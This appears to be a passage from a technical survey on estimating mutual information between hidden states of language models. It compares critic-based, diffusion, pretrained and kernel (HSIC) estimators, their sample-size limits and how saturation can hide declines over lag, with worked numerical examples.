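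E_true is the average over true pairs and E_mismatched the average over mismatched ones. The inequality holds for any critic. The best possible critic returns ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]. Its average over true pairs is the mutual information, while its e^T averages exactly 1 over mismatched pairs, so the logarithm is zero and the bound is exact. MINE (mutual information neural estimation, 2018) trains a critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible. One training step goes as follows:

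1. Run the language model on a batch of texts and collect the pair (x, y) from each.
2. Apply the critic to every true pair and average the scores.
3. Combine each x with the y of a different text, apply the critic, and take the logarithm of the average of e^T.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2. If the true pairs average 1.5 and e^T averages 0.8 over the mismatched pairs, the batch gives 1.5 − ln 0.8 = 1.72 nats, or 2.49 bits.
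5. Change the critic's weights slightly in the direction that raises this value.

After many steps, the value on texts held back from training is the estimate.

*Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied MINE to GPT-2, Gemma and OpenLlama. Their critic had ten layers, each half the width of the one before, and they trained it for up to 10,000 passes with batches of 300,000 samples. They reported needing more than 300,000 samples for a good estimate, though a single consumer graphics card could handle the computation.

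One experiment shows how hard a critic's output can be to interpret, although it compared successive layers at the same token rather than different time steps. It measured how much more information passes from one layer to the next for a whole sequence than for a single token, and found that the difference grew with model size. One of its datasets contains all 303,600 ordered lists of four countries from a set of 25. If every list produces a distinct state, as the injectivity theorem implies, the exact values above the embedding layer are log₂ 303,600 = 18.2 bits for the sequence and log₂ 25 = 4.6 bits for the single token, so the difference is 13.6 bits for every model. Any variation between models on this dataset must therefore reflect how easily the critic could separate their states, not how much information the states held.

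Several other estimators use a critic with a different formula. NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm:

I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[T] − E_mismatched[e^(T − 1)].

In the example above, NWJ gives 1.5 − 0.8/e = 1.21 nats, compared with 1.72 for the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For the same critic and batch, the NWJ estimate is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan estimate.

For each x, InfoNCE uses a critic to score K candidates for y, only one of which is the true partner, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The estimate is log₂ K plus the average base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true partner, so it can never exceed log₂ K. With 64 candidates and a probability of 1/4 each time, the estimate is 6 − 2 = 4 bits. Scoring every x against every y takes K² evaluations per batch, which Foresti and co-authors found too slow on raw images.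 Encoding x and y separately and scoring each pair by a dot product takes less computation.

SMILE keeps the Donsker–Varadhan formula but limits how large or small e^T can be for mismatched pairs, so that a few extreme scores cannot dominate the average. This reduces the estimate's variance, but capping the high scores can push the estimate above the true value.

Critics require few assumptions about the data and can handle wide vectors. Foresti and colleagues found that critics stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but could not estimate high values. The size of the critic hardly mattered. Critics are therefore a reasonable choice for wide states that share only a few bits.

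A classifier's error rate can also give an estimate. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, draw k values of X at random, collect many values of Y for each, and train a classifier to identify which X produced a given Y. If the information is spread thinly over many roughly independent dimensions, the best achievable error rate depends only on k and the mutual information. With k = 2 and an error rate of e, their formula reduces to

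Î(X; Y) = [Φ⁻¹(1 − e)]² nats,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An error rate of 10% gives 1.64 nats, or 2.4 bits. Choosing between two classes can reveal at most 1 bit, so the rest of the estimate comes from the assumption that other pairs of X values would be equally easy to tell apart.

The design suits generated text, because a researcher can stop at an earlier state, sample many continuations from it, and collect a later state from each. But the assumption that information is thinly spread is hard to check, and the estimate goes to infinity as the error rate approaches zero.

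### Density and generative models

Generative estimators model the probability distributions themselves, whereas a critic learns only the ratio between two distributions. The most direct version uses the identity I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). One network learns to predict y without seeing x, another learns to predict y from x, and the estimate is the first network's average loss minus the second's. Each loss is higher than the entropy it estimates, and the two errors can differ, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

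A model of discrete data may already provide the probabilities needed to compute mutual information. Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, study networks that fill in missing tokens in any order. To find how much information two missing tokens share, they set one token to each possible value in turn and record how the prediction for the other changes. Doing this for every pair of cells in a Sudoku grid, which has 81 cells and 9 digits, takes 1 + 81 × 9 = 730 runs of the model. They also train a small network to predict all the pairwise values from the hidden states in a single run. Using these predictions to fill in several weakly related cells at once solves 63.6% of hard puzzles in about 15 runs, compared with 61.6% in 54 runs when filling in one cell at a time. The method measures dependence between tokens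 as the model predicts them, given the visible ones, and not the information that two hidden states share.

**Normalising flows** are networks that compute a one-to-one function, which leaves mutual information unchanged. One approach trains a flow for each variable so that the transformed pair is close to jointly Gaussian, and then uses the exact Gaussian formula:

I(X; Y) = ½ ln [ det Σx det Σy / det Σxy ].

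The Σs are the covariance matrices of the transformed x, the transformed y and both together, and det is the determinant. The result is accurate only to the extent that such a simple form can describe the dependence. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) relaxes this restriction to a simple form by using flows for the separate distributions of X and Y, then fitting a more flexible model, called a copula, to the dependence between them. The method still has to estimate a covariance matrix, and that estimate fails when there are many dimensions and few samples.

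**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise that a researcher has added to the data. To estimate I(X; Y), a network learns to remove noise from x twice, once with y available and once without it. If y is unrelated to x, it is no help and the two networks make the same predictions. The more they differ, the more information y carries about x. MINDE, a 2024 estimator, adds up the differences over all noise levels:

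I(X; Y) = ½ ∫ g(t)² E‖s(x_t | y) − s(x_t)‖² dt.

Here x_t is x after noise has been added for a time t, g(t) sets how quickly the noise grows, and s, which the network learns from denoising, is the direction in which noisy samples become more probable. The MINDE-J variant adds noise to both variables. It repeatedly failed on image data in the benchmark by Foresti and co-authors, while the conditional version, MINDE-C, worked on most of the tests.

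In tests, diffusion estimators scaled better than critic-based estimators to many dimensions and high mutual information. In one test, two 64-dimensional Gaussian variables shared 128 nats, and MINDE-C estimated about 100 from 100,000 samples. Transforming each coordinate to a uniform distribution, which does not change the true value, lowered the estimate to about 50 nats. With small samples, MINDE-C tended to overestimate the mutual information.

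MINDE also has to start from a small amount of noise, so it misses information that depends on very fine differences between states. This is a drawback if the aim is the exact mutual information. For a deterministic network, where the exact value is trivial, the starting noise level partly determines what the estimate means, so a study should report that level.

*FMMI* (2025) uses a flow-matching model, which moves samples gradually from one distribution to another. One version learns to turn mismatched pairs (x, y) into true pairs, and computes mutual information from how much the flow expands or compresses the samples. Another version turns the overall distribution of x into its distribution for a given y. For two states of 2,880 numbers each, the second version works in 2,880 dimensions instead of 5,760.

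### Path sampling for whole time series

The estimators above treat each sample as a pair of fixed-length vectors. A researcher may instead want to know how much information a series of later states shares with a series of earlier inputs. Each series can be joined into one long vector, but the vector's dimension grows with every time step.

Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026), in *ML-PWS*, avoid this by predicting the series one step at a time. Their method needs an input series s with a known distribution and an output series y:

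1. Train a network to predict each value of y from the input so far and the earlier values of y. In their tests it outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian.
2. Multiply these step-by-step probabilities to get Q(y | s), the probability of the whole output series given the input.
3. Draw many new input series from the known distribution, and average Q(y | s′) over them to get Q(y), the probability of the output when the input is unknown.
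4. Average ln [Q(y | s) / Q(y)] over the recorded pairs.

Few randomly drawn inputs could have produced a particular long output, so a simple average in step 3 would need an enormous number of draws. Path weight sampling, an earlier method from the same researchers, concentrates the computation on plausible inputs.

With enough draws, the expected result never exceeds the true mutual information, even if the network in step 1 is inaccurate. An inaccurate network overestimates both H(Y) and H(Y | S). Because step 3 gets Q(y) from the same network instead of training a second one, the error in H(Y | S) is always at least as large as the error in H(Y), so the difference between the two estimates is either correct or too low.

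The method was tested on 1,000 simulated series of 30 steps each, and its estimates matched the exact computed value throughout, while MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE gave estimates far below it. Training two separate networks for the two entropies gave estimates that were too high when the relationship was strongly nonlinear. The method was also applied to 50 nerve cells from a salamander's retina. Together the cells carried much less information about a moving bar than the sum of their individual values, because their responses overlapped.

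When a language model generates its own text, the input distribution is known because more prefixes can be sampled from the model. This makes path sampling a promising way to study how a prefix affects a long run of later states. But the simulated series had only one or two output values per step, and predicting full hidden states would require a far larger network. The states would also need added noise, because Q(y | s) has no finite density when the input determines the output exactly.

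### Pretrained estimators

Critics and generative models normally have to be trained again for every pair of variables. A study of 36 layers at ten lags would need 360 trained networks even if it compared each layer only with itself. Several recent estimators are instead trained once on artificial data and then work on new samples without further training.

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, generated 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information and trained a network to predict the value directly from the samples. They designed it for 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. On the types of distribution in its training data, its mean squared error was about a tenth of KSG's or less. On new types, its mean squared error was about a fifth of KSG's, but its typical error was still almost 3 nats, or about 4 bits, on true values of up to 40 nats. A second version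 also gives a range for each estimate.

MIST is not guaranteed to converge to the correct value. Gritsai and colleagues report that it also failed tests of basic properties of mutual information, including the data-processing inequality. It might therefore show information rising from one processing step to the next when that is impossible, so small differences between layers would be weak evidence of a real change.

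Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi (2026), in *ALICE*, trained a transformer to do the work of a diffusion estimator. It receives a set of samples and predicts how to remove noise from a further sample in three cases: with noise on both variables, on x alone and on y alone. A fixed formula converts the differences into mutual information. They tested it on 40 artificial problems with 2 to 100 dimensions for x and y together:

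| Estimator | Mean error with 1,000 samples (nats) | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE Base | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| MINDE | 0.353 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| InfoNCE | 0.887 | 0.123 | – |

With 1,000 samples, the next best method was canonical correlation analysis, a linear technique from 1936, with an error of 0.195 nats. It takes almost no compute, so it is worth running alongside any neural estimator. Model size mattered on the seven problems with 50 or 100 dimensions. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000, the error of the 85-million-parameter Base model fell from 0.153 to 0.086 nats, while that of the 19-million-parameter version rose from 0.197 to 0.241 nats.

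*InfoAtlas* (2026) describes another pretrained estimator, which needs only one pass through its network. It handles high-dimensional data by slicing, which measures dependence between low-dimensional projections of the two variables. The paper reports that it is as accurate as the best neural methods. Franzese and colleagues, who have a competing estimator, measured its error at 0.25 to 0.28 nats at every sample size, which is lower than InfoNCE's error with 1,000 samples but higher with 5,000.

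### Compressing first

Two hidden states of 2,880 numbers each have far more than 100 dimensions, so the usual approach is to shorten both vectors and apply an estimator to the short versions. Functions of x and y cannot share more information than x and y do (the data-processing inequality), so an accurate estimate on the shortened vectors is a lower bound on the information the originals share.

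Foresti and co-authors found that compressing data before passing it to a neural estimator made a large difference, even though the estimator might be expected to learn its own compression. On raw colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, critics failed completely. After an image-recognition network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE's error was at most 0.02 nats and KSG's at most 0.01, for true values of up to 2.3 nats. With 512 numbers per photograph, MINE's error was still at most 0.05 nats, but KSG did not finish in the time allowed and MINDE became unstable.

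This was a favourable case because the paired photographs shared only their category, such as "dog" or "ship", and image-recognition features preserve categories well. With hidden states, nobody knows in advance which features carry information about the past. Principal component analysis, the most common way to shorten vectors, keeps the directions in which the states vary most. It may therefore discard a bit about an earlier token if that bit is recorded in a direction with little variation, and keep larger variations unrelated to the past.

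Latent-MI, a 2024 method, trains the compression to preserve the information the two variables share, then applies KSG. The training needs enough data to learn what to keep. In tests by Gritsai and co-authors with at most 500 samples, Latent-MI was slightly less accurate than KSG alone. Fitting the compression on one set of texts and estimating on another prevents the compression from preserving accidental patterns in the sample.

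### Choosing an estimator

The table gives starting points, based on the conditions in which each method did well. The boundaries are approximate, and "strong" dependence means more than a few bits.

| Samples | Size of each variable | Expected dependence | Estimator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more than the number of cells; about 3,000 for 16 × 16 codes | A small set of labels | Any | Plug-in, minus its bias | Too high if the table is sparse |
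| 10–500 | Up to about 16 numbers | Weak to strong | MIST, with KSG for comparison | Large errors on unfamiliar distributions |
| Hundreds or more | A few numbers, or up to about 16 after good compression | Weak to moderate | KSG | Too low if dependence is stronger than expected |
| Thousands | A few numbers | Strong | Nearest neighbours with a correction for uneven density | Still too low if the variables are nearly deterministic |
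| 1,000–10,000 | Up to 50 numbers | Weak to moderate | ALICE Base, with canonical correlation for comparison | Untested on wider data |
| 10,000 or more | Up to several hundred numbers, after compression | Weak to moderate | InfoNCE or MINE | Too low if dependence is strong |
| 100,000 or more | Tens of numbers | Strong | MINDE-C or conditional FMMI | Sensitive to the shape of the distributions; high computing cost |
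| About 1,000 series or more | A whole series with few values per step and a known input distribution | Strong | ML-PWS | Too low if the step-by-step model is poor |
| Any | Thousands of numbers | Any | Compress, then use the row for the new size | Compression may discard the shared information |

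## Why estimates fail in high dimensions

The estimate comes out too low when two states share a lot of information, and several of the risks in that table are instances of this problem. A better network or longer training only partly helps, because a finite number of states limits what anyone can conclude.

An artificial example gives a sense of scale. Take an earlier and a later state of 768 numbers each, the width of GPT-2 Small. Both are Gaussian, each coordinate of the earlier state has a correlation of 0.5 with the matching coordinate of the later one, and all other correlations are zero. The formula for a Gaussian pair gives ½ log₂ [1 / (1 − 0.5²)] = 0.2075 bits for each pair of coordinates. The pairs are independent of each other, so their contributions add up:

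I(X; Y) = 768 × 0.2075 = 159 bits, or 110 nats.

A single coordinate is a poor guide to its partner, but 768 weak relationships make a very large total.

### What N samples can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Consider any procedure that turns N samples into a number B, and suppose B is a guaranteed lower bound: whatever the distribution of the data, B is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then, for any distribution and any N of at least 50, B is at most

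2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. For a million samples this is 47 bits. Guaranteeing 159 bits would take about 10²³ samples.

Critics have a tighter limit because they compare a set of true pairs with a set of mismatched ones. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states that with N independent samples of each, no guaranteed bound can exceed ln N nats, which is about 20 bits for a million samples. The argument comes from McAllester and Stratos. If P is the distribution of true pairs and Q the distribution of mismatched pairs, mutual information is the average of log(P/Q) over true pairs.

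1. Construct a third distribution, Q′, that draws from Q almost every time but from P once in every N draws on average.
2. Q′ gives every pair at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it. The ratio of P to Q′ therefore never exceeds N, and its average logarithm never exceeds ln N.
3. At least a quarter of the time, N draws from Q′ include none from P. They then look exactly like N draws from Q.
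4. A bound that is valid for every distribution has to stay at or below ln N on samples from Q′. It must therefore almost always do so on samples from Q as well, however large the true value is.

The proof of the 2 ln N + 5 version relies on repeated values. If a variable has many more than N² equally likely values, N samples of it will probably all be different, as they would be if it had infinitely many. A researcher with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 distinct states therefore can't tell from the sample whether the collection holds a hundred million texts or 10¹⁰⁰.

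The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimate can be accurate without a guarantee, and an assumption about the data can remove the limit. If we know that the states in the example are Gaussian and that all matching coordinates have the same correlation, only that correlation is unknown, and 1,000 samples supply 768,000 pairs to estimate it from. The typical error in the total is about 0.6 bits out of 159. If we assume only that the states are jointly Gaussian, we have to estimate 768 × 768 correlations between them. The total is then about 46 bits too high with 10,000 samples and about 0.4 bits too high with a million.

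McAllester and Stratos tested this workaround on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 106 nats. The difference between the losses of two predictive models, one with access to Y and one without, gave 104 nats, even when the models used a logistic distribution instead of the correct Gaussian one. MINE gave 35 nats, NWJ 50 and InfoNCE 4.9, although the researchers had tuned every method's settings against the known answer.

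They also applied the method to text, training language models on 68,348 pairs of related news articles. They estimated that the paired articles share 120 bits of information, though no guaranteed lower bound from that many samples could exceed 39 bits. When the articles were paired at random and should have shared no information, the estimate was −2.4 bits.

### The ceiling on InfoNCE

The log₂ K ceiling on InfoNCE has a simpler cause, which is visible in the full formula. For a batch of K pairs and a critic f,

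Î(X; Y) = (1/K) Σᵢ log₂ [ e^f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) ].

The sum over j includes the true pair, and all its other terms are positive. The denominator is therefore at least 1/K of the numerator, so the fraction is at most K and the estimate is at most log₂ K. With 4,096 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed 12 bits, even if the critic is perfect. Reaching 159 bits would take about 10⁴⁸ candidates.

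In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved that InfoNCE is a true lower bound by deriving it from NWJ. In their derivation, the critic divides each score by the average score of all K candidates. The term that makes NWJ unstable then averages exactly 1 for any critic and drops out of the formula. Including the true pair in that average makes InfoNCE stable, but it also limits how high the estimate can go.

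Other estimators fall between InfoNCE and NWJ, with a setting α between 0 and 1 and a ceiling of log₂ (K/α). With K = 4,096 candidates and α = 0.01, the ceiling rises only from 12 to 18.6 bits, and the variance rises too. Another improvement, which takes less computation, is to train the critic on small batches and use a large K only for the final estimate. If the estimate rises by almost one bit each time K doubles, it is at its ceiling and the true value is probably higher.

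### Why MINE and NWJ become unstable

The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which MINE uses, and the NWJ formula have no fixed ceiling. Both, however, require the average of an exponential over mismatched pairs. With an ideal critic, that exponential is the ratio

r = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)),

and its exact average over mismatched pairs is 1. In the Gaussian example, r is about 10⁻⁶³ for a typical mismatched pair. The average reaches 1 only because an extremely small share of mismatched pairs happen to look like true ones, with values of r around 10⁴⁸.

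A sample of a million mismatched pairs will contain none of these. The largest r in it would be around 10⁻²³, so the sample average would be close to 0 instead of 1. The Donsker–Varadhan formula subtracts the logarithm of that average, which would make the estimate roughly 100 bits too high even with an ideal critic.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, turned this into a general result about variance. For a single mismatched pair,

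Var(r) = E_mismatched[r²] − 1 = E_true[r] − 1 ≥ e^I − 1,

where I is the true mutual information in nats. The second equality holds because weighting mismatched pairs by r turns them into true pairs. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. Averaging over n pairs divides the variance by n, so the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n. The same limit applies to the Donsker–Varadhan estimate when n is large. In the example it is about 10⁴⁸/n. Keeping the variance steady requires n to grow in proportion to e^I, so each additional bit of information doubles the number of pairs needed.

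A non-ideal critic can give estimates with lower variance, but its bound is then further below the true value. SMILE makes a similar trade-off by limiting the exponential. Song and Ermon found that, on 20-dimensional variables, its variance was almost a hundred times lower than NWJ's at a similar bias. Limiting the exponential reduces the damage from rare pairs, but it cannot replace the information they would have provided. When Song and Ermon combined two independent pairs of images, which should double the mutual information, the critics' estimates hardly rose unless the original value was small.

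### Where estimators saturate in practice

The July 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues shows how these limits look in use. In one set of tests, they gave each estimator 100,000 samples of variables with 1 to 64 dimensions. The true value was 2 nats per dimension, so it rose from 2 to 128 nats. They repeated every test ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the average estimates for Gaussian variables, in nats:

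| Dimensions of each variable | True value | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ | KSG | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 15.7 |
| 16 | 32 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 31.0 |
| 64 | 128 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 99.6 |

InfoNCE estimates stop at 6.24 nats, which is ln 512, the ceiling for 512 candidates. MINE and NWJ estimates level off between about 6 and 10 nats, and KSG estimates start to fall. Another nearest-neighbour method, WKL, averages 57 nats when the true value is 64, but with a standard deviation of about 35 nats between runs.

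In high dimensions, an estimator can give nearly the same result on every run and still be far from the true value. Across the ten runs at 64 dimensions, the InfoNCE estimate was a twentieth of the true value, but its variance was only about 10⁻¹⁴, so error bars from repeated runs would have been too small to see.

Researchers already knew that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Foresti and colleagues argue that for estimators that assume nothing about the distribution, this number also grows exponentially with the mutual information itself. In their one-dimensional example, X is a random number between 0 and 1, and Y records which of n equal intervals X falls in. X and Y share ln n nats, and it takes at least n samples to see every value of Y. Estimating 159 bits in this way would take at least 2¹⁵⁹ samples. In a test with four dimensions and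 a true value of 8 nats, the KSG estimate rose from 5.2 nats with 1,000 samples to 6.6 with 10,000 and 7.4 with 100,000.

MINDE-C avoids the exponential growth if the mutual information per dimension stays moderate, as it did in these tests. But it can overestimate mutual information extremely with small samples. In the same four-dimensional test, it gave 360 nats with 100 samples, 29 with 1,000 and 8.1 with 10,000.

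The benchmark also identifies three difficulties that a larger sample does not easily cure:

- **Numerical precision.** For two numbers with a correlation of 0.999999, the mutual information is 6.56 nats, and an error of one millionth in the correlation changes it drastically. Computers commonly store numbers to about this precision. The 768-dimensional example avoids the problem because each of its correlations is only 0.5.
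- **Rare events.** Suppose one text in a hundred contains a random 20-bit number that both states record, and the states share nothing else. The mutual information is 0.28 bits, almost all of it due to 1% of the texts. With 100 texts, even a perfect critic would typically be off by about 0.26 bits. On a test of this kind with 10 true nats, KSG's error was 6.4 nats, compared with 3.8 on Gaussian data.
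- **Curved data.** Foresti and colleagues used one-to-one functions to bend Gaussian data into an S-shaped sheet, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. At 5 true nats, the average error of InfoNCE was 3.2 nats on the sheet and 0.3 on ordinary Gaussian data.

### How saturation hides a decline over lag

Suppose the correlation between matching coordinates in the 768-dimensional example falls as the lag grows:

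| Lag (tokens) | Correlation | True value (bits) | Highest possible InfoNCE value with 4,096 candidates (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 159 | 12 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 97 | 12 |
| 32 | 0.3 | 52 | 12 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 23 | 12 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The states lose 86% of their shared information between lags of 8 and 64 tokens, but a graph of the estimates would be flat over that range. The graph would then drop sharply at a lag that depends on the number of candidates, though a reader might take the drop to mean that the model retains information for about 64 tokens. With only 64 candidates, the estimates cannot exceed 6 bits, and the graph would look almost flat up to 128 tokens.

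KSG could even make a decline in shared information look like a rise, since its estimate in the benchmark fell from 8.9 to 5.0 nats while the true value rose from 16 to 128. The number of dimensions also rose, which may explain the fall. Such a reversal could therefore occur in a study that joins more states into a block at some lags than at others, but might not if the vectors are the same size at every lag.

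### Do hidden states have few dimensions?

Real hidden states may be easier to handle than the Gaussian example, because a vector of 768 numbers can vary in far fewer than 768 independent ways. The number of independent ways the states vary is their intrinsic dimension. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers are enough to locate a point on it. A common estimator, TwoNN, compares the distances from each state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The higher the intrinsic dimension, the closer the ratio of these distances tends to be to 1.

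Published estimates of intrinsic dimension are low. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models, including GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 to 2,048 numbers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a typical range of 5 to 38 for widths of 768 to 4,096. In *Transformer Stages*, Kowshik and Loftus (2024) summarise work by Emily Cheng and colleagues that found around 10 dimensions in states of 4,096 numbers. The dimension usually peaks in the middle layers, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) reproduces this pattern with samples of 10,000 Wikipedia passages.

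*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the usual estimators of intrinsic dimension give values far too low when the true dimension is high, and that the error grows with the dimension. The paper also proves that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer if each layer stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, which holds for most kinds of layer. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, so they cannot be following the true dimension even approximately.

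This proof is more convincing for image classifiers than for language models. In a classifier, each layer is a function of the layer below. In a language model, the state at the last token also takes in information from other positions through attention, so its dimension could really rise. In addition, texts of limited length form a finite set, and a finite set of points has an intrinsic dimension of exactly zero. The measured values must therefore describe how the states are spaced at the resolution of the sample. An estimate of 20 suggests that a summary should keep at least 20 numbers, but it does not show that 20 are enough.

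Even a reliable value of 20 would not solve the whole problem, because the ln N limit does not depend on dimension, and KSG recovered only 8 of 32 nats in the benchmark with 16 dimensions and 100,000 samples.

### Estimating something smaller

A researcher can instead replace each state with a short learned summary and estimate the mutual information between the summaries. This worked on the paired CIFAR-10 photographs because a few numbers could hold everything they had in common. In the Gaussian example the information is spread evenly, so keeping ten matching coordinates on each side preserves only 2.1 of the 159 bits, and no other linear summary of ten numbers preserves more. Estimators can handle 2.1 bits easily, but that is about 1% of the total. If the estimate declines as the lag grows, the decline is also ambiguous, because the later state may still hold the information in directions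 that the summary leaves out.

**Sliced mutual information** projects each state onto a random direction to get one number per state, so there is no need to choose a summary. It measures the mutual information between the two numbers, then averages the result over many pairs of directions. Nearest-neighbour methods work well because each estimate involves only two numbers. The average is zero only if the states are independent.

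However, the sliced value no longer measures how much information the states share. In the Gaussian example, two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the projections have a typical correlation of only about 0.02. The sliced value is about 0.0002 bits, while the true value is 159 bits. A variant that searches for the most strongly related directions gives 0.21 bits.

Sliced values also depend on the scale of the coordinates. Multiplying one matching coordinate in both states by a very large number makes nearly every projection reflect that coordinate. This raises the sliced value from 0.0002 to about 0.21 bits, although the true mutual information does not change. Processing a state can therefore raise its sliced information, contrary to the data-processing inequality. A difference in sliced values between two layers may reflect only the relative sizes of their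 coordinates.

Ozair and colleagues change the quantity in another way, because a critic can score well by using a few obvious differences between pairs and ignoring everything else the pairs share. Their Wasserstein dependency measure is based on the average distance mismatched pairs would have to move to become true ones. A tiny difference between states then counts for little, even if it identifies the pair perfectly. The result is a distance instead of a number of bits, and depends on how the researcher measures distance between states.

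### Comparing conditions

Many questions about memory need only a comparison, such as whether the state at token 150 holds more about an earlier state than the state at token 600 does. Poole and colleagues describe a bound that suits this purpose. Train a model q(x | y) to give the probability density of the earlier state x from the later state y. Then

I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[ln q(x | y)] + h(X),

where h(X) is the entropy of the earlier state, defined with densities. That entropy is very hard to estimate, but it is the same for every later state. It therefore cancels when a researcher subtracts the bound at one lag from the bound at another, leaving only the difference between the two models' average scores.

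In the Gaussian example, a linear model predicts each coordinate of x with an error variance of 0.75 when the correlation is 0.5, and 0.84 when it is 0.4. The difference in average score is 384 × ln(0.84/0.75) = 43.5 nats, or 63 bits, which matches the true fall from 159 to 97 bits, up to rounding. InfoNCE with 4,096 candidates would show no change. The ln N limit also doesn't apply to average scores of this kind, because if the individual scores are bounded, the sampling error of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, whatever the mutual information is.

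Comparing scores at two lags is accurate only if the model falls short of the best possible score by the same amount at both. If the state at token 600 holds the same information about the earlier state as the one at token 150, but in a form that is harder to decode, the scores will differ and the information will appear to have declined. A more basic problem is that, without added noise, there is no finite best score when the later state exactly determines the earlier one. The researcher therefore has to add the same noise to the earlier state at every lag and use the same kind of model, number of texts and amount of training.

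Saturated estimates can't be used to compare conditions. If two InfoNCE estimates are both at a ceiling of 12 bits, their difference is zero whatever the true values are. To compare lags with InfoNCE, a researcher first has to discard enough detail from the states, or use enough candidates, to bring every estimate well below the ceiling.

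## Kernel and similarity scores used in place of mutual information

Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so many studies of language models compute an easier score instead. The most common is HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. Its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n texts, according to *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024). *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025) notes that HSIC is a practical replacement for mutual information in information bottleneck training, but has the drawback of not being measured in bits.

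### How HSIC works

HSIC is large when texts with similar earlier states also have similar later states. It needs a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two vectors are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for vectors much farther apart than the bandwidth σ. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compare the earlier states of every two texts i and j, and put the similarities in an n × n table K.
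2. Do the same for the later states to get a table L.
3. Centre both tables: from each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
4. Multiply each entry of one centred table by the matching entry of the other, add up the products, and divide by (n − 1)².

*Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) writes this as

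HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²,

where multiplying by the matrix H does the centring and tr is the sum of the diagonal. The kernel never compares an earlier state with a later one, so the two can come from different layers or have different widths.

A kernel also corresponds to a list of functions of x, often an infinite one. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between the functions of x and the functions of y. If the lists are rich enough, every covariance is zero only when X and Y are independent. The condition is that the kernel is "characteristic", meaning that no two different distributions give the same averages for all its functions. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) states this condition for the product of the two kernels. Gretton (2015) showed in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that each kernel only needs to be characteristic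 separately. Gaussian kernels are characteristic at any bandwidth, according to *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014). The linear kernel, which is the dot product, is not characteristic, and HSIC with linear kernels detects only linear relationships.

### Three points by hand

Suppose a sample from the earlier example, where X is −1, 0 or 1 and Y is its square, contains each pair once. With σ = 1, points at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.607 and points at distance 2 have a similarity of 0.135.

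| Points compared | Similarity in x | Centred | Similarity in y | Centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First with itself | 1 | 0.472 | 1 | 0.087 | 0.041 |
| Second with itself | 1 | 0.158 | 1 | 0.350 | 0.055 |
| Third with itself | 1 | 0.472 | 1 | 0.087 | 0.041 |
| First with second | 0.607 | −0.079 | 0.607 | −0.175 | 0.014 |
| Second with third | 0.607 | −0.079 | 0.607 | −0.175 | 0.014 |
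| First with third | 0.135 | −0.393 | 1 | 0.087 | −0.034 |

The last three rows count twice because each comparison appears twice in the full table. The products add up to 0.124 before rounding, and dividing by (3 − 1)² gives an HSIC of 0.031. A linear kernel gives exactly 0, as correlation does.

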